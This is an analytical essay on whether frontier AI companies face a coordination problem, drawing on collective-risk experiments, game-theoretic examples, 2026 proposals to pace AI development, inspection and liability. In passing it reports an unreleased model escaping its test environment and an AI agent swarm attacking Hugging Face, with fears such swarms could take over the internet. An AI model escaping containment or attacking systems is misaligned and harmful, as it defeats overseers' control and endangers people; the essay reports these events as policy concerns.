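None of these companies would stop alone, so we can't tell them apart by watching them race. We can learn more from their response to a joint limit, and several of them proposed one in the autumn of 2026.

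### Six students and a shared loss

People may fail to make a joint sacrifice even when they would all gain from it. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes the rules of an experiment by Milinski and colleagues (2008). Each student in a group of six received €40 and had ten chances to put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, it paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change, and the students kept the rest of their money. If it fell short, they lost the rest with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%. Ten groups played at each probability.

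| Chance of losing the money | Average kept if everyone gives €20 | Average kept if nobody gives | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

In the 10% version, selfish students do better if nobody pays, and in the 50% version it makes no difference to them. So only the 90% version clearly tests whether people can make a deal that benefits them all, and half of the groups failed it. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* notes that most groups missed the target by a small margin, which is worse than not trying. If six students give €19 each in the 90% version, each has €21 left and a 10% chance of keeping it, worth €2.10 on average, compared with €4 if nobody gives anything.

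Many estimates of the risk from AI are closer to 10% than to 90%. Students facing a 10% risk would still have gained by removing it if each had paid less than €4. Developers who put the risk at 10% might therefore accept a limit out of self-interest, but only if they had to give up less than a tenth of what they stood to lose.

*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports a similar experiment, in which groups did better when players could tell each other how they felt about the game and how they expected it to go. The messages helped cooperative players keep contributing after the group had fallen behind, but didn't change the behaviour of committed free riders.

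### When nobody knows where the danger starts

Milinski's students knew exactly how much they had to raise, but AI developers don't know how capable a system has to be before it becomes dangerous. That uncertainty makes cooperation much harder.

Suppose each of ten developers would lose 3 units by holding back and 20 in a catastrophe, and they know that a catastrophe will happen unless all ten hold back. Each then has a selfish reason to hold back if the other nine do, because it would lose 3 instead of 20, so they only need to trust each other to hold back.

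Now suppose the developers don't know how many of them must hold back to prevent a catastrophe, and any number from one to ten is equally likely. When nine are holding back, the tenth can lower the chance of a catastrophe by only 10 percentage points by joining them. That is worth 2 to it, but it would have to give up 3, so it goes ahead. The same is true of every other developer, so they each lose 20, when they would each have lost 3 if all ten had held back.

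*Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* credits Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg with showing that an uncertain threshold can turn a problem of trust into a prisoner's dilemma. Their experiments support this. According to a review of this research in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, groups usually avoid a catastrophe when they know the threshold and almost always fail when they don't. Groups that face an uncertain threshold still cooperate more than groups that face none.

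A penalty for crossing an agreed limit gives developers a known threshold, even though the limit can't show them where the real danger starts. The penalty may not have to be large. In the example, a developer that holds back loses only 1 more than it gains, so any fine above 1 would be enough.

### A race between pairs

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied 338 people who raced in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved her one step, or unsafe development, which moved her one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also raised her own risk of a setback if she won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the experiment.

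The researchers found no significant difference in how careful players were at 60% and at 90%, though they had expected more care at 90%. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either, but their odds of choosing unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high if their rival had just chosen it. Players who were behind also took more risks, though this result was weaker. These findings need to be replicated, because they come from analyses the researchers added after finding nothing in their planned tests.

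If real developers behave like this, warning them about the risk may do less than showing each one that its rivals are being careful. But the players had no way to agree on a limit, and a setback hurt only the player who took the risk. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would accept a limit to prevent a shared disaster.

Companies with shareholders are also very different from students with €40 each. Companies can sign contracts, hire inspectors and ask a government to punish cheats. But the students bore the whole loss when they failed, while an AI company would bear only a tiny part of the harm from a catastrophe. The experiments show that groups can miss a deal that is good for every member, and which conditions make this more likely, but they don't measure how often companies would miss one.

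### Four endorsements in nine hours

OpenAI briefly slowed its training on its own. On 18 August 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. Ten days later, OpenAI began training a much more powerful model.

On 12 September, four days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower development. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk endorsed the essay within about an hour, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it later that day.

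*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for the change. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet. He proposed that each leading company give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that their governments seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators this access, and the limits on pace depended on other companies and on governments.

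Amodei thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and that a coordinated plan could provide that time without companies losing their commercial advantage.

A joint limit faced several obstacles. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* quotes Connor Martin, a national security specialist, who thought the companies saw themselves in a kind of prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to sell shares to the public, and AI stocks fell after the announcements. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) adds that the White House didn't want to lose the US lead over China. Amodei accepted that any slowdown could last no longer than this lead, because Chinese projects would then overtake American companies.

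Competition law was another obstacle, because a promise by rivals to improve their products more slowly can look like a cartel, even if its purpose is to prevent deaths. Amodei wanted the government's help with this, while Altman said OpenAI needn't wait for an antitrust exemption before working on safety. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. Companies generally face less legal risk when they ask for a law than when they make a pact among themselves.

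On 29 September, President Trump gathered six companies to sign a one-page accord, which he called "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, and it is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Amodei signed but called it only a start.

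Altman reportedly described the dilemma to his staff in October. Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), a Chinese article based on a report in The Information, lists three routes he discussed for governing superintelligence. The world could create an agency like the one that inspects nuclear facilities, the main laboratories could merge, or one company could get far enough ahead to stop all the others. He preferred the agency and rejected the last route, but told staff that OpenAI couldn't give up its competitive position while it waited for others to coordinate.

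### Limits on capability

In November, OpenAI's leaders moved from the general idea of slowing down to a possible rule. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported that Jakub Pachocki wanted shared limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 to the two words that actually come next, their geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is its reciprocal, 4. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss, instead.

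A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits would rise over time, but developers would need adequate safeguards before each increase.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures, of a kind companies rarely share, and offered to work on common measures. But he thought that loss missed much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit based on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Developers measure loss after pretraining, before reinforcement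 learning trains the model to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore stop pretraining just short of the limit and put everything it saved into reinforcement learning.

Pachocki had suggested using other measurements too, so this objection isn't fatal. A bigger weakness is that, in Kaplan's description, each laboratory would adopt the limits individually and promise not to cross them early. A company could drop that promise if it started to lose.

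### What the companies have given up

Endorsing a limit that may never be adopted costs a company very little. Suppose the limit would cost the company $20 billion, while endorsing it would earn $1 billion worth of goodwill from politicians, customers and staff. Even if the company hopes the limit is never adopted, it gains by endorsing it as long as this raises the chance of adoption by less than five percentage points.

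Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman at least acknowledged that the shift towards safety would require sacrifices. Those made so far have been small.

| Step | Company | What it gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsing slower development | All four | Almost nothing directly |
| Admitting outside evaluators | Anthropic, and OpenAI by promise | Some secrecy and staff time |
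| Delaying its sale of shares | OpenAI | Access to public investors, though it sought at least $30 billion privately |
| Waiting 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones | Anthropic | Two weeks of the new model's help |
| Delaying the next model's pretraining | Anthropic | At least six weeks |

Anthropic's 14-day waiting period and its delay date from the end of November, when Amodei published a second essay. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a slower pace overall. The law would impose a longer wait of 60 to 90 days, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), which draws on a Reuters report.

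Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this offer grossly inadequate. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that it would take six more generations of models to reach extremely dangerous capabilities. Six waits of 14 days would add 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add between one year and a year and a half, which is in the range that Amodei hoped for in September. So on Häggström's assumption, Amodei's own goal requires the law, and Anthropic's voluntary wait would provide less than a quarter of the delay he hoped for. Both totals probably overstate the delay, because people and older models could continue the research during each wait.

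The six-week delay sounds more expensive, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the company would have been ready to start sooner. Investors weren't alarmed. Anthropic's shares, which it had earlier sold to the public at $83, rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement, to $98.85. Investors may have expected something worse or thought the promise would keep regulators away.

Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it doesn't.

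### Two opposite tests of sincerity

Barnett's test for a coordination problem was whether companies raced ahead while lobbying for limits on everyone, and in 2025 he knew of none that did. By the end of 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had proposed limits on their whole industry while their companies kept building more powerful models. This fits his description of a coordination problem quite well and largely removes his earlier evidence against one.

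David Sacks, a former Trump official who still advises the president on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that if they refused, everyone would know they only wanted regulation that suited them. But a refusal wouldn't prove that, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also refuse.

A company in such a dilemma should take small steps alone, where they sacrifice little or help it directly, and call for everyone to take larger ones. Anthropic's 14 days and its proposed 60 to 90 days follow this pattern. But a company that just wanted to look responsible and expected Congress to do nothing would act the same way. If a strict law came close to passing, the insincere company would try to weaken it, unlike the sincere one.

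Amodei's position also differs from the simplest version of the dilemma, in which everybody would rather nobody built the technology. He considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, and says he would stop only if he came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The evidence of 2026 therefore suggests that some leaders would prefer a slower race, but not that they privately want to abandon it.

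### Whether a limit would protect the leaders

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial pressure could make AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked for a slowdown.

Some of the proposed rules could make it harder for smaller developers to catch up. If audits and evaluators cost $100 million a year, that is 0.2% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, but half of revenue for one that takes in $200 million. Exempting small developers, as some American state laws do, removes much of the larger company's advantage, although a newcomer would still have to pay once it became a serious rival.

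A cap on capability would stop the leader first and let the others catch up, so leading companies that only wanted to keep out competitors should oppose one and support expensive paperwork instead. Amodei and Altman have both supported some limit on the pace of the most advanced work, which is slight evidence that keeping out competitors isn't their only aim. But a cap could also protect large companies. Once everyone's models are equally good, a newcomer can't win customers with a better one, while the established companies still have their brands, data centres and contracts.

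Karpf mainly asked whether the industry should regulate itself at all, a question that matters even if Amodei is sincere. A developer that sincerely wants a limit may still choose one that is too loose, because it would bear most of the burden of a strict limit but only a small part of the harm from a weak one.

### Checking that rivals comply

A limit is worth much less to a company that can't tell whether its rivals are keeping to it. In the example of the two laboratories, each gets 0 if both take care and −1 if both hurry, while one that hurries alone gets 1. Suppose they face this choice every month, and if either catches the other cheating, they both hurry from then on. Write *q* for the chance of catching a cheat and *d* for the chance that the race continues for another month. Cheating once gains 1 now and costs an expected

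*q* × *d*/(1 − *d*)

later. The agreement holds if that cost is at least 1.

| Chance that the race continues each month | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|
| 95% | 5% |
| 80% | 25% |
| 60% | 67% |
| Below 50% | No rate is high enough |

While the end of the race is far off, even poor inspections can deter both laboratories from cheating, because each has a lot to lose if the agreement collapses. Near the end, one month of cheating could win the race, so the threat to stop cooperating afterwards no longer works. Someone else then has to punish the cheating laboratory or physically stop it. This is a reason to set up inspections early, but also to doubt that voluntary ones would last until the end of the race, when they matter most.

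METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how far outside inspection of AI developers has progressed. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had unusually good access to the company and was free to publish its broadest conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, though METR could disclose the removal. METR also found that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even a well-informed inspector may be unable to say clearly whether a company has broken a limit on how much AI speeds up research.

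An agreement can work despite the secrecy if rivals all trust the same inspector. An inspector who reports only whether a developer is within the limit reveals very little about its research. The inspector's independence is therefore very important. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have been planning a joint standards body, but Huxiu reports that they still disagree about whether the body should test models itself or leave that to others.

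Limits that are easy to check would also help. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Computing power is probably the easiest to inspect, because it needs large buildings, expensive chips and a lot of electricity. But the same chips can train a new model or serve customers, so inspectors would still need to see what the company was running on them.

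A limit would be harder to verify in China, since the American government can't simply send METR into a Chinese company. In his second essay, Amodei welcomed White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents, which can help after an accident but can't show whether developers are keeping to a limit.

### Making developers pay for the risk

Liability could make developers pay for the harm their projects do to others, even if no one agrees on a limit. Amodei wants any new regulation to leave existing liability in place but rejects the view that liability alone is enough. Mowshowitz agrees on both points and thinks that with liability alone, companies' incentives still wouldn't match everyone else's.

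Amodei wants companies to be liable when they fail to take reasonable care. This encourages them to do dangerous work carefully, but it doesn't make them consider whether to do it at all. Suppose a project would earn a company $1 billion and, even with every reasonable precaution, would cause outsiders an expected loss of $3 billion. If the company took those precautions, it would owe nothing, so it would go ahead. Under strict liability, which applies however careful the company was, it would expect to pay $3 billion and would cancel the project.

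As described earlier, strict liability is weak because no company could pay for a global disaster. A company would also owe very little for a near miss. The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, so OpenAI would have owed little in damages. Yet Amodei considered it one of the two main reasons to slow the whole industry. A regulator could respond to such an event by lowering the limit for everyone, whereas a court can only award damages for harm already done.
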